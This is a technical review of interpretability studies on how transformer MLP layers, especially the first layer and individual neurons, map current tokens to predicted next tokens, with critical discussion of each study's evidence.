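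Chang and Bergen scored each subnetwork by correlating its surprisal with that of the bigram distribution. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token. The best subnetwork for each model had a correlation between 0.96 and 0.99, whereas the full models reached only 0.58 to 0.74 because they also use earlier context. A correlation can be high even if one set of surprisals is consistently larger than the other, but Chang and Bergen report similar patterns using cross-entropy.

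The correlation levelled off at roughly 10 million weights in small and large models alike. For most of their analysis they chose sparser subnetworks, just before the correlation starts to drop:

| Model | Weights kept | Share of non-embedding weights | Correlation with bigram surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 7.2 million | 8.5% | 0.953 |
| Pythia 1B | 1.4 million | 0.17% | 0.959 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.9 million | 1.1% | 0.952 |
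| GPT-2 large | 0.7 million | 0.10% | 0.946 |

These percentages make the subnetworks look more self-contained than they are. The Pythia 1B subnetwork uses all of the model's roughly 200 million embedding and unembedding weights, plus 1.4 million weights from the rest of the model.

In every model analysed this way, MLP0 contains more of the subnetwork's weights than any other layer, though not necessarily more than half. At the end of Pythia 1B's training, the MLP layers together hold 82.1% of the subnetwork and the attention layers hold the other 17.9%. Most of the attention share is in the matrices that transform information rather than those that determine which positions to attend to. This makes sense because a bigram prediction depends only on the current token.

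The share outside MLP0 grows during training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes a phase in which bigrams describe language models' predictions best, before longer sequences do. In Pythia 1B, the bigram subnetwork kept improving for more than 2,000 training steps after the full model passed this phase. It peaked around step 4,000, when 500,000 weights gave an estimated correlation of 0.949. By the last step, 143,000, the same number of weights gave only 0.919. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training partly reuses these weights for more refined predictions, which makes the bigram information harder to extract.

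### The rotation towards the next token

The residual stream starts as a representation of the current token and must end as a prediction of the next one. Chang and Bergen measured how much of this change happens in each layer. They collected activations for 128,000 tokens in context and fitted two linear maps per layer, one from the layer's activations back to the input embeddings and one forward to the final layer's activations.

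Each map is a square matrix whose eigenvalues describe how much it stretches and rotates the space. For example, a map that doubles every length in a plane and turns it by 30 degrees has the eigenvalues $\sqrt{3} \pm i$, with magnitude 2 and angle 30 degrees. Chang and Bergen ignored the magnitudes, because stretching a direction leaves its information in place, and took the median angle over all eigenvalues. A small median means that the two sets of activations already line up well.

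In GPT-2 large, the embeddings are 70.5 degrees from the output representation by this measure. The first layer reduces this to 46.3 degrees and moves the representation 56.2 degrees away from the input. So one layer out of 36 removes about a third of the angle to the output. The bigram subnetworks show the same jump. In the one for Pythia 160M, the first layer reduces the angle to the output from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. Random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each part of the model show a much smaller effect. The jump is weaker in the bigram subnetwork of Pythia 1B than in the full model.

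"First layer" here means the whole first block, including attention, so the measure doesn't separate MLP0's effect from attention's. The evidence linking the rotation to MLP0 comes from the subnetworks, which reproduce the rotation with weights mostly in MLP layers.

The rotation also doesn't prove that the model makes a bigram prediction after its first layer and then revises it. Chang and Bergen explicitly don't claim this, because they see no reliable way to test it. The logit lens often fails in early layers, while the tuned lens can produce bigram predictions before the model has computed anything. In Pythia 1B and a retrained GPT-2 small, a fitted linear map turned the raw embeddings into predictions that correlated above 0.9 with bigrams, with no transformer block in between. The tuned lens therefore can't show where the model computes a bigram prediction.

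*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that early layers rank high-frequency tokens at the top, and interprets these as statistical guesses that later layers refine. Frequent tokens are often likely bigram continuations, so the early layers could be predicting bigrams or making a cruder guess that barely depends on the current token.

### What the model loses without the bigram weights

A set of weights could be sufficient for bigram predictions even if the full model never uses it to make them. To test this, Chang and Bergen removed each bigram subnetwork from its full model and measured the loss on 1.2 million tokens of new text. For comparison, they also removed a random subnetwork with the same number of weights in each part of the model, and what they call an optimal subnetwork, found by training a mask to reproduce the full model's predictions with as few weights as possible.

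Removing the random weights had almost no effect. Removing the bigram subnetwork did about as much damage as removing the optimal one, and sometimes more, even though the optimal subnetwork was larger in every model (nearly 7 times larger in GPT-2 large). Without its bigram subnetwork, GPT-2 large continued a prompt with only line breaks. The bigram subnetwork of Pythia 1B alone produced phrases such as "the best way to see the best way to the same time", where each word fits the one before it but the phrase as a whole makes no sense.

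The bigram and optimal subnetworks also share many weights. In Pythia 1B, 38% of the bigram subnetwork lies inside the optimal one, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. In GPT-2 small, the share is 14%, or 7 times the chance level. The sparsest optimal subnetworks correlate better with bigrams than with the model they were meant to approximate. Bigram predictions are apparently the best approximation to a language model when very few weights are available.

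These ablations show that the selected weights matter far more than their neighbours, but not that they matter because they produce bigram predictions. The random control matches the bigram subnetwork in the number and location of its weights but not in their magnitude, so part of the difference could arise if the mask tends to select large weights. If later layers also use MLP0's output for other purposes, removing its most important weights would disrupt those too.

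### The same concentration in untrained models

The result hardest to reconcile with the claim about MLP0 comes from untrained models. When Chang and Bergen trained masks on these models, the masks again kept more weights in MLP0 than in any other layer, even though the models' weights were random and MLP0 couldn't have learned anything about bigrams.

This is possible because choosing which weights to keep is a form of learning. With hundreds of millions of yes-or-no choices, a mask can produce a useful function from random weights. Chang and Bergen suggest that the loss for next-token prediction may favour the first layer in any transformer, perhaps because gradients are larger in early layers. The same loss trains both the model and the mask, so the subnetwork's location could reflect the search as much as the model.

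They give three reasons to think that the subnetworks in trained models are still meaningful. Untrained models yield lower correlations, the subnetworks in trained models reproduce features of the residual stream such as the rotation, and removing them does great damage. Their own control weakens the first reason:

| Correlation with bigram surprisal | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
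|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork of the trained model | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Subnetwork of the untrained model | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Subnetwork of untrained layers with trained embeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Trained embeddings alone | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |

With trained embeddings and unembeddings, random layers support a bigram subnetwork almost as good as the trained model's. The low correlations in untrained models thus come mainly from their embeddings, not their MLP layers. The embeddings alone are far from sufficient, so the layers must contribute something, but they needn't have learned it beforehand. But Chang and Bergen trained these subnetworks without a penalty on size, and such subnetworks typically keep about half of the weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether random layers would also support one that keeps only 0.17% of them.

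The evidence for MLP0's role in trained models therefore comes from the rotation and, above all, the ablations. Removing random subnetworks with just as many weights from MLP0 had almost no effect, so the result depends on which weights the mask picks there and not just on the layer. However, individual neurons that map tokens to likely successors occur in all layers, not only in MLP0.

### Removing MLP0 from GPT-2 small

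MLP0 also matters in a task unrelated to bigrams. In the Mary-and-John experiments of Wang and colleagues, it was the only MLP layer whose removal alone did much harm to performance. Replacing its output with the average over sentences with other names reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model preferred the wrong name on average. Removing all the later MLP layers together had a similar effect, with a logit difference of −1.1.

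At the last position of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the current token is "to", as it is in the sentences used for the average. Unless the first attention layer has already brought in the names, MLP0's output at that position is nearly the same in all of these sentences, and replacing it with the average changes little. The damage must then come mostly from replacing MLP0's output at earlier positions, such as "Mary" and "John", where it can affect the final logits only through attention heads. The damage therefore does not show that MLP0 writes "Mary" into the prediction.

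Wang and colleagues identified those heads, three "name movers" that attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction. To test the copying, the researchers took the residual stream at a name just after MLP0 and multiplied it by a head's weights and the unembedding. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The stream after MLP0 therefore represents the name in a form that these much later heads can read.

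Together with the deletion test in *Copy Suppression*, this suggests that later layers mostly get the identity of the token at each position from MLP0's output. If the ablation replaces that output with an average over many names, the heads that detect the repeated name and the heads that copy the other name all receive poor information. Ablating MLP0 could therefore break the task even if MLP0 does not choose between Mary and John, just as removing the embedding presumably would.

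The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from ablating bigram subnetworks. Damaging MLP0 should cause a large loss whether the layer predicts the next token or only prepares the current token for later layers, and it may well do both.

### Models whose MLP layers see only the current token

In an ordinary model, it is hard to separate what an MLP layer does with the current token from what it does with context. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, removed the difficulty by training models from scratch whose MLP layers can't receive any context. Every MLP layer, however deep, gets the original embedding of the current token, $x_0$, instead of the residual stream:

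$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \text{Attention}(x \text{ and the streams before it}) + \text{MLP}(x_0).$$

In these models, only the attention layers take the residual stream as input. An MLP layer's input depends only on the current token, so the layer has 128,256 possible inputs, one for each token in the vocabulary. One can therefore compute all its outputs in advance and replace the layer with a lookup table indexed by token. For the largest model, with 24 layers and 1.2 billion parameters, the tables take 12.6 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

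To see how the tables are organised, Jaiswal and colleagues grouped all the tokens by the neurons they activate in the first layer. The groups were easy to interpret. Punctuation marks, personal names and places each formed clusters, as did tokens with similar linguistic properties. Related tokens share many neurons, so the layer doesn't store every token separately. Clustering was also strong in the other layers, though slightly weaker in the middle of the model.

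They also scaled down all the MLP outputs. Halving them reduced accuracy on the easy science questions of the ARC benchmark from 52% to 32%, but on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, only from 70% to 68%. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers matter more for recalling information than for reasoning. The contrast between these two tests supports that conclusion, but some of their other evidence is weaker. Winogrande, one of their reasoning tests, offers two answers per question, so guessing would score about 50%. The model scored only 52% with its MLP layers at full strength, which left little room for a drop. The largest drop, from 36% to 11%, was on LAMBADA, which they count as a recall test although its designers chose passages whose last word depends on the wider context.

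The first few MLP layers were the most important here too. Removing one layer's table at a time did the most damage there, even though all the layers receive the same input and could in principle do the same lookup. In a comparable conventional model, removing late MLP layers was also harmful, which Jaiswal and colleagues attribute to disruption of the residual stream.

Cutting MLP layers off from context raises perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) when the total number of parameters is the same. After training on 50 billion tokens, a conventional model with 737 million parameters had a perplexity of 19.7 on web text, and a MemoryLLM of the same size had 22.1. Even a MemoryLLM with 1.2 billion parameters reached only 20.9. MemoryLLM compares better if one counts only active parameters, which exclude the stored tables. The 737-million-parameter version has 245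 million active parameters, and it beat a conventional model with 265 million, which had a perplexity of 23.2.

A hybrid version, Flex-MemoryLLM, closes most of the gap by moving some of each MLP layer's parameters into a linear layer that takes the residual stream as input. With about three-eighths of the MLP parameters moved, the largest hybrid came close to the conventional model with the same total number of parameters. Much of an MLP's work can therefore be a pure token lookup, but some access to context helps. These results don't show how much context the MLP layers of an ordinary model use, because the attention layers of a MemoryLLM may have learned to compensate for its MLP layers' lack of context.

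### Context reaches the first layer

In ordinary models, even MLP0 receives some context, because an attention layer comes before it. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found from GPT-2's weights alone that its first attention layer favours nearby tokens and helps join the pieces of words that the tokenizer splits. The current token in such a word is only a fragment, so a mapping based on it alone would often be useless.

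*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes how early layers put such pieces together. Attention writes a small signal that identifies the first piece, and an MLP layer combines this signal with the embedding of the current piece. Zeroing the second MLP layer's output lowered a score for successful assembly from 0.95 to 0.78. Zeroing MLP0's output had a similar effect, whereas ablating any layer beyond layer 3 left the score above 0.93.

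The first layer also responds to much wider context. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, examined six of the twelve attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small. These heads spread their attention over a long stretch of text and depend only weakly on what the tokens are. Their combined effect on the input to neuron $j$ of MLP0 is approximately a weighted sum over the surrounding tokens,

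$$\sum_i p_i \, c_j(t_i),$$

where $p_i$ depends on the position of token $t_i$ and $c_j(t_i)$ is that token's contribution to the neuron. One can compute $c_j$ for the whole vocabulary from the weights and a single sample text, which provides the scale of the attention scores. The list of tokens with the highest and lowest contributions then indicates which kind of text activates the neuron.

This procedure revealed that hundreds of the layer's 3,072 neurons are context-sensitive. Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. "British", "Labour", "favour" and "centre" anywhere in the surrounding text raise its activation, while "color", "center" and "Texas" lower it. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religious texts or computer code. On 1,000 random web texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contribution of the six heads, though it was less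 accurate for texts with an unusual share of common words, such as the Bible.

At least some MLP0 neurons, including these, respond to context as well as the current token, so the layer is not just a fixed lookup table for the current token. A neuron like 704 could help the model prefer "colour" over "color" later on, which a bigram prediction from "the" cannot do. But Gibson fixed the current token to "the" and measured only what enters the neurons, so the analysis doesn't show how strongly the same neurons respond to context at other tokens, or how much their output changes the model's predictions.

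## Can a single neuron link a trigger token to the tokens it promotes?

For a neuron to link a trigger token to a target token, the trigger must activate the neuron, and the neuron's write vector must promote the target. Researchers can check both conditions by reading activations and weights. But a neuron that meets both may still not affect the prediction, for instance because other neurons cancel its contribution. Only an intervention can show that the prediction depends on the neuron, and some of the best-known results on single neurons don't include one.

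### What activates a neuron, and what comes next

Geva, Schuster and colleagues checked the two conditions separately in their key-value study. They used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and sampled 10 neurons from each layer. For each neuron, they computed the activation at every position in the training set and kept the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared.

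The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9 (counting from one) most patterns were shallow, and often the examples had the same last word. One neuron in the first layer, for example, responded to text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 on, topics such as TV shows were more common. When the researchers deleted single tokens from the examples, deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, but it had less effect in the upper layers. A single trigger token is therefore a reasonable description mainly of neurons in the lower layers. Even there, the 25 strongest examples don't show what else activates a neuron more weakly.

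Next they projected each write vector onto the vocabulary and compared its top token with the word that actually followed the neuron's strongest example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5%. A random guess would match 0.0004% of the time, so 3.5% is thousands of times better than chance. Even in the best layers, the two didn't match for the great majority of neurons, though the test is strict because it uses only one example per neuron and there are about 270,000 words to choose from.

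For some neurons, the top token matched the next token much more often. Of the 100 write vectors with the most peaked projections, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top token followed at least one of the neuron's 50 strongest examples. The top token for neuron 881 in layer 15 is "part", which came next in 92% of the neuron's top examples, such as "owing in large". For a neuron whose top token is "jail", that token came next in only 4%.

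In this model, the neurons with the clearest single-token triggers mostly don't have readable predictions. One explanation is that lower layers write in a form that the unembedding can't decode. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, names this as the main limitation of vocabulary projection.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues also looked at the minority of cases where a layer's top token matched the top token of at least one of its neurons. In 60% of these cases the token was a common word such as "the" or "of", and in 43% the input was shorter than five tokens. They suggest that single neurons may store very common patterns, while other predictions need a combination of neurons. The study did not alter any neurons, so it doesn't show how much the predictions depend on a given one.

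### Write vectors promote groups of tokens

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the tokens a write vector promotes belong together, rather than whether it predicts the exact next word. They took 10 write vectors per layer from the same 16-layer model and from GPT-2 small. Annotators read the top 30 tokens for each vector and named any concept shared by at least four of them. For comparison, the annotators did the same for random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones, and for the summed outputs of whole MLP layers.

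| Share of top tokens that fit a concept | 16-layer model | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Single write vectors | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole-layer outputs | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The figures for write vectors and whole-layer outputs exclude groups of function words and punctuation. Typical groups were drinks ("coffee", "tea", "soda") and relative pronouns ("which", "whose", "whom"). Annotators also found concepts in random vectors, which shows that people find patterns in noise, but in the 16-layer model all of these concepts were groups of names. In GPT-2 small, 24.9% of the real vectors' top tokens fitted a concept based on meaning, compared with 4% for random vectors.

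These groups appeared in every layer, unlike agreement with the next word. So a write vector in a low layer can be readable even if its top token isn't the next word. But a neuron that promotes "coffee", "tea" and "soda" together can't single one out. Predicting one target token also requires other neurons, or a residual stream that already favours that token.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues then examined whether MLP layers work by promoting good candidates or by eliminating bad ones. They ran 2,000 sentences through the 24-layer GPT-2 and recorded the 10 neurons with the largest outputs in each layer. When an MLP layer lifted the model's final prediction to first place, where it stayed, the most favourable of the 10 neurons added 8.5 to that token's logit, the least favourable subtracted 4.9, and the mean was +1.3. When an MLP layer pushed the leading token out of first place, the figures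 for that token were +4.0, −3.6 and +0.1. Since this mean is close to zero, the token seems to lose first place mainly because neurons promote other tokens. In the last two layers, however, some neurons push the leading token down strongly.

In this study's intervention, the researchers picked 10 GPT-2 neurons with top tokens such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their activations at 3 while the model generated text. On 1,225 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, the share of toxic ones fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. The write vectors thus shift the output roughly as their projections suggest, but the experiment does not show which inputs normally activate these neurons.

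### Neurons that detect a token and suppress it

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) started with the tokens that trigger neurons. They studied OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use ReLU, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero, and the researchers could record when a neuron was active without choosing a threshold. They did this for more than 5 million tokens of text and code.

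They call a neuron a token detector if it passes three steps:

1. Five or fewer tokens account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.
2. From these, they keep the tokens that activate the neuron at least 95% of the time they occur.
3. The remaining tokens must together still account for at least 95% of its activations.

Such a neuron is almost always active when the current token is one of its tokens, regardless of the preceding text, and almost never active otherwise. This pattern is much stronger evidence of a trigger than a list of top examples, because it covers all of the neuron's activations. The tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter or a leading space.

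Token detectors appear in the first half of the network, and larger models have more of them. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351, but each of its layers contains more than 35,000 neurons, so token detectors are rare even in this model. Many of the other neurons never activated, including over 70% in some layers. In models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the number of token detectors rises over the first layers and then falls. Models with 13 billion or more parameters already have many in the first layer.

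In the largest model, each layer mostly detects tokens that the layers below it don't, so the detectors cover more than 10,000 tokens across all layers but at most about 1,500 in any one layer. If these detector neurons carry bigram mappings, ablating one layer would presumably remove the mappings for some tokens and leave most others intact.

To see what the detectors write, Voita and colleagues projected their write vectors onto the vocabulary and read both ends of the list. These are three examples from the largest model:

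| Layer | Trigger tokens | Promoted | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | title, titles | holder, holders, sponsor | title, titles |
| 5 | weather | patterns, conditions | weather |
| 10 | school, schools, schooling | girl, boy, district | school, schools |

Many of the promoted tokens are likely continuations of the trigger, as in "title holder", "weather patterns" and "school district". Such a neuron is close to a row in a bigram table, which lists one trigger word and a few likely successors.

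Surprisingly, the write vectors of over 80% of token detectors point away from the neuron's own triggers. The "weather" neuron has a projection of 0.11 for "patterns" and −0.07 for "weather", so each unit of activation raises "patterns" by 0.18 relative to "weather", and more than a third of that comes from lowering "weather". Voita and colleagues argue that the model explicitly removes the current token from the residual stream. Earlier work had assumed only that later additions outweigh it.

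The study examined activations and weights without switching off any neurons, so it does not show whether the trigger would persist in the stream without the detectors. A write vector unrelated to its trigger would also point away from it about half the time, so 80% is well above chance but far from universal. As before, it is unclear whether projecting early-layer write vectors through the unembedding gives meaningful results. Still, if these projections were meaningless, it would be hard to explain why the suppressed tokens match the triggers so often.

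In OPT 350m, unlike the other OPT models, Voita and colleagues found no permanently inactive neurons and no comparable group of neurons that respond to only a few tokens. They think this is because OPT 350m applies normalisation after each attention and MLP layer, whereas the others apply it before, but they didn't train matching models to test this. Token detectors may therefore depend on details of the architecture as well as on the statistics of language.

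OPT also contains neurons that respond to a token's position in the text, regardless of what the token is, and whose write vectors don't seem to promote any meaningful set of words. These neurons don't fit the key-value account at all. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten of them together cover all possible positions.

### The " an" neuron in GPT-2 large

Another approach starts from a prediction and searches for the neuron behind it. Miller and Neo (2023) used this approach to isolate a neuron for the token " an" (including the leading space) in GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, numbered here from zero. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) builds on their finding.

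Miller and Neo first needed a prompt on which the model preferred " an" to " a", and such prompts were rare. They chose a sentence about a pear tree followed by a similar, unfinished one: "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave " an" a 64% probability of coming next.

They first used the logit lens to track the logit of " an" minus that of " a" through the layers. For most of the model, the difference shifted towards " a", which makes sense because it is the more common article. At the layer 31 MLP, the difference jumped by about 1.5 in favour of " an".

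The next experiment patched activations one layer at a time. The corrupted prompt had "lemon" in place of "apple", which made " a" the right answer. MLP layers 0 and 31 stood out. Restoring layer 31's MLP output recovered 49% of the clean logit difference.

They then patched the neurons of layer 31 one by one, which is possible because neurons in the same layer don't feed into each other. Neuron 892 alone recovered 50%, slightly more than the whole layer. So the other neurons' changes between the two prompts had almost no net effect, or worked slightly against " an".

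The neuron's write vector has a larger dot product with the unembedding of " an" than with that of any other token, and no other neuron in the model has a larger dot product with " an". The neuron also promotes variants such as " An". On about 10 million tokens of varied text, the model ranked " an" first more often as the neuron's activation increased, and always did at the highest activations. This correlation extends the result beyond the apple prompt, but only to cases where the model predicted " an". It did so about 1,500 times, although the word occurred 12,000 times.

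Miller and Neo found that patching the neuron recovers as large a share of the logit difference between the clean and corrupted runs as patching the whole layer, and concluded that the rest of the layer was "entirely unhelpful". One reader objected that the layer appeared to contribute about 1.5 to the logit difference and the neuron only about 0.4. They replied that the 1.5 was an absolute change in the logit difference, while the 0.4 was a share of the difference between the two runs. They weren't sure why patching the layer recovered only about half when the logit lens attributed nearly all of the logit difference to it. One possibility they raised was that in the corrupted run the MLP of layer 33 adds to the logit for " a", and patching layer 31 does little to change that.

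The reply clears up the units but doesn't fully answer the question. The neuron's share of the 1.5 would be its own direct logit attribution on the clean prompt. Patching doesn't measure this, because it leaves out anything a neuron adds equally on both prompts. So the other neurons in layer 31 may supply part of the 1.5 even if they don't help distinguish apples from lemons.

The patching result also comes from one pair of prompts and one direction. It shows that patching the neuron is enough to restore half of the difference, but not that the neuron is necessary for predicting " an".

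The neuron also relies on earlier context, so it does not simply link one token to another. It acts at the token "picked", which does not determine whether "a" or "an" should follow, so information about "apple" has to arrive through attention. In a later discussion, Miller and Neo noted that the neuron's read vector also points towards " an", though less strongly than its write vector, and that the neuron may partly boost an existing signal. If so, earlier components compute the prediction " an", and neuron 892 amplifies it.

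A search for similar neurons gave mixed results. A neuron in layer 28 that seemed specific to " though" also promoted " however", and its activation was a much noisier predictor of either word. Some neurons and tokens matched each other far better than they matched anything else, and the top five of these pairs showed strong correlations.

### Attention heads that activate next-token neurons

If a neuron such as 892 has no trigger at its own position, attention heads must bring the information that activates it. Neo and colleagues looked for these heads. They call a neuron a next-token neuron if its write vector closely matches the embedding of one token, which in GPT-2 is also its unembedding. Each neuron's score is

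$$s_i = \max_t \; w_i \cdot u_t,$$

and they took the 40 neurons with the highest scores in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 large. From 10,000 varied texts they selected the 20 that activated each neuron most. They then shortened each text from the beginning for as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation, which leaves only the part of the context that matters.

To find the heads responsible, they took the dot product of each earlier head's output with the neuron's read vector. They counted a head as active on a prompt when this value was more than two standard deviations above the mean. Heads that were active on only some of a neuron's prompts were the informative ones, because comparing those prompts with the rest shows what the head responds to.

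One attention head associated with the neuron for "as" is active for phrases such as "as early as" and "as high as", but not for "such as" or "so long as". The neuron for "number" has separate associated heads for rankings ("peaked at number one") and identification numbers ("passport number"). One neuron can therefore promote the same token in several contexts, each through a different head. On this account, the trigger is a phrase or a sense of a word, and the head detects it.

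The evidence for how general this is comes from a less direct test. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 write an explanation of when each head is active, then predict from that explanation alone whether the head would be active on new prompts. A score of 1 means all the predictions were right, and guessing gives about 0.5. The mean in GPT-2 large was 0.575. Some heads scored far higher, but for a typical head the explanation helped only a little. The low mean may be partly due to GPT-4, which failed to identify when a head was active because the prompt repeated an earlier phrase. The method also found explainable heads in smaller GPT-2 models and in two Pythia models.

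They also ablated individual heads by setting their output to zero. In all three GPT-2 models they tested, the probability of the neuron's token fell significantly more on prompts where the head had been active. The drop was small compared with the original probability, which they attribute to similar heads or backup heads taking over. They didn't ablate the neurons, and a head can also raise a token's logit directly or through other neurons. The experiment therefore supports the link from head to token, but not the claim that it runs through the next-token neuron. Ablating the head while holding the neuron's activation fixed would show how much of the effect bypasses that neuron.

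### Evidence from newer models

OPT and GPT-2 have the older, ungated MLP layer. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined 12 gated models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. For every neuron, they computed the cosine similarity between the direction it reads and the direction it writes. A neuron adds more of what it detects if the two directions are the same, which they call enrichment, and removes what it detects if the directions are opposite, which they call depletion.

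In all 12 models, the median similarity was positive in the early layers and negative at the end. This could still be compatible with the finding that neurons in the first half of OPT suppress their triggers, because the two studies measured different things. Gerstner and Schütze compared each neuron's write vector with its own input vector and took the median over a whole layer. Voita and colleagues compared the write vector with the vocabulary vector of the trigger token, and only for the small minority of neurons that detect single tokens. Those neurons could suppress their triggers even in a layer where most neurons enrich. We can't tell whether trigger suppression carries over to gated models without searching them for token detectors.

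An enrichment neuron could also map one token to another. Gerstner and Schütze, who classify neurons by their weights alone, give the example of a neuron that detects Ireland and writes Dublin. Because the two concepts are related, their vectors may be similar enough for the neuron to resemble an enrichment neuron. The gate can add a further condition, as in their illustration of a neuron that strengthens the prediction "review" only if the stream also indicates that a verb should come next. In many real neurons, they found that the gate and input vectors are nearly orthogonal but seem to represent the same concept, so that the neuron checks for it twice.

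Several studies of recent models have used interventions. *Weight Patching* (2026) intervened on the weights of Llama 3.2 3B to rank its neurons by their importance for following instructions, then projected the top-ranked neurons onto the vocabulary. For those closest to the output, the highest-scoring words were recognisable and task-specific. Choosing neurons by their effect is a better test than choosing them for their tidy word lists, because it avoids selecting neurons that are readable but unimportant. However, the paper presents the words as word clouds, which are more an illustration than a measurement.

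*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) examines a different mapping, from a token to the letters it contains. The study ablated the 100 most influential neurons for each letter position in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell only modestly for the first and second letters but much more from the third letter on. The paper's proposed explanation is that the token's embedding already holds information about its first letters, while later letters depend more on neurons that use context. The ablation shows that these neurons matter as a group, but because it removed 100 at a time, it doesn't show that any single one is necessary.

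In models of this size, the closest thing to a test of individual neurons involves whole concepts. Avrahamy and colleagues describe earlier work by Hong and others, who found neurons in Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B that each strongly promote the words of one concept. Ablating a concept's neurons made the models worse at producing knowledge about it. This is evidence that the neurons are necessary, which is missing for the " an" neuron, but it doesn't show which token triggers them. These neurons are also unusual, since most neurons are polysemantic and mix several concepts.

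## How does an MLP apply a relation, such as country to capital?

Language models can name dozens of capitals, but neurons that map one specific token to one other seem to be rare. Merullo and colleagues studied the output of whole MLP layers rather than single neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, they moved an MLP output from a prompt about Poland into one about China, which raised "Beijing" in the model's predictions. This is the main evidence that the MLP adds a shared offset for different countries, though the success rates over many countries are more mixed than this example suggests.

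### The argument stage and the function stage

Merullo and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer, which they call early decoding. For the question about Poland, the lens gives nonsense in layers 0 to 11. Later, "Poland" becomes the top token, a stage they call argument formation. At layer 19 the top token switches abruptly to "Warsaw". They call this function application, by analogy with a function that takes a country and returns its capital. After that the top token stays the same, which they call saturation. The ranks of the two words form an X when plotted against depth.

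The study looked for this pattern in three tasks: giving the capitals of 248 countries and territories, giving the past tense of 1,567 verbs, and capitalising the first letter of a colour word. The third task uses questions about coloured objects. The prompt includes a worked example about a silver keychain with the answer "Silver", so the model should answer a question about a brown sheet of paper with "Brown", even though the prompt contains only "brown".

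Merullo and colleagues found the X pattern in most of the models they tested, from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to BLOOM (176 billion). The switch came about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The pattern looked clearer in larger models, but they note that this may be because deeper models offer more points at which to measure. They plotted only prompts that the models answered correctly.

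The list of top-ranked tokens at a layer is weak evidence about mechanism by itself. "Poland" could top the list at layer 18 merely because attention heads have copied the word there, without the MLP layer using it. The researchers therefore intervened to test whether the MLP layer uses it.

### Transplanting an MLP output

The researchers saved the vector that layer 19's MLP added at the last position of the Poland question. They then gave the model a nonsense prompt such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The repetition leads the model to predict "China", and the prompt doesn't mention capitals. As the model processed this prompt, they replaced the MLP outputs of layers 18 to 23, the last six in the model, with the saved vector. They did the same for uppercasing and past tense, each with a vector saved from a single example.

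| Task | Right answer becomes the top token | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Uppercasing | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

In many of the remaining cases, the right answer rose without reaching the top. Judged by mean reciprocal rank, the right capital moved from about 10th to 3rd place. For the capitals of US states, it moved from about 17th to 4th, although the vector came from a question about a European country. Regular verbs moved from about 7th to 3rd, and irregular verbs from about 6th to 3rd.

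A success rate of 21.3% is low for a complete explanation of how the model finds capitals, but much higher than we would expect from a vector that encodes only "Warsaw", which could be right for just one country. The errors also don't look like those of a lookup. In most failures, the country in the prompt, such as "China", remained the top prediction. Occasionally a seemingly random city replaced it, such as Vienna for Armenia.

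Replacing six MLP outputs also removes whatever those layers would normally have added, so comparing the result with the unmodified model doesn't separate the two effects. For uppercasing, a further experiment does. Removing the MLP layers in the top third of the model reduced accuracy on the coloured objects from 41% to 4.5%. Adding the saved vector in their place raised it to 29.5%, while subtracting the vector reduced it to zero. Merullo and colleagues also observed that subtracting the vector turns capital letters into small ones, as one would expect of an offset, since subtracting it should reverse the mapping. If the vector were a stored entry for "Silver", subtracting it would give no reason for "Brown" to become "brown".

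The vector also worked on more natural prompts, which ask for a capital without a worked example. GPT-2 Medium tends to begin its answer with a full sentence ("The capital of Poland is"), so it names the city immediately only 5.6% of the time. Inserting the saved vector in the last layers raised this to 33.0%. The question already mentions capitals, so the vector may only make the model give the answer sooner.

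Inserting the vector at just one layer moved the right answer up but didn't make it the top prediction. The average gain was about the same at any layer from 18 on, so several late MLP layers probably push in a similar direction. This makes the size of the intervention somewhat arbitrary. Six copies of one layer's output may not add up to what the six layers would have written, and the layers were chosen because they gave good results.

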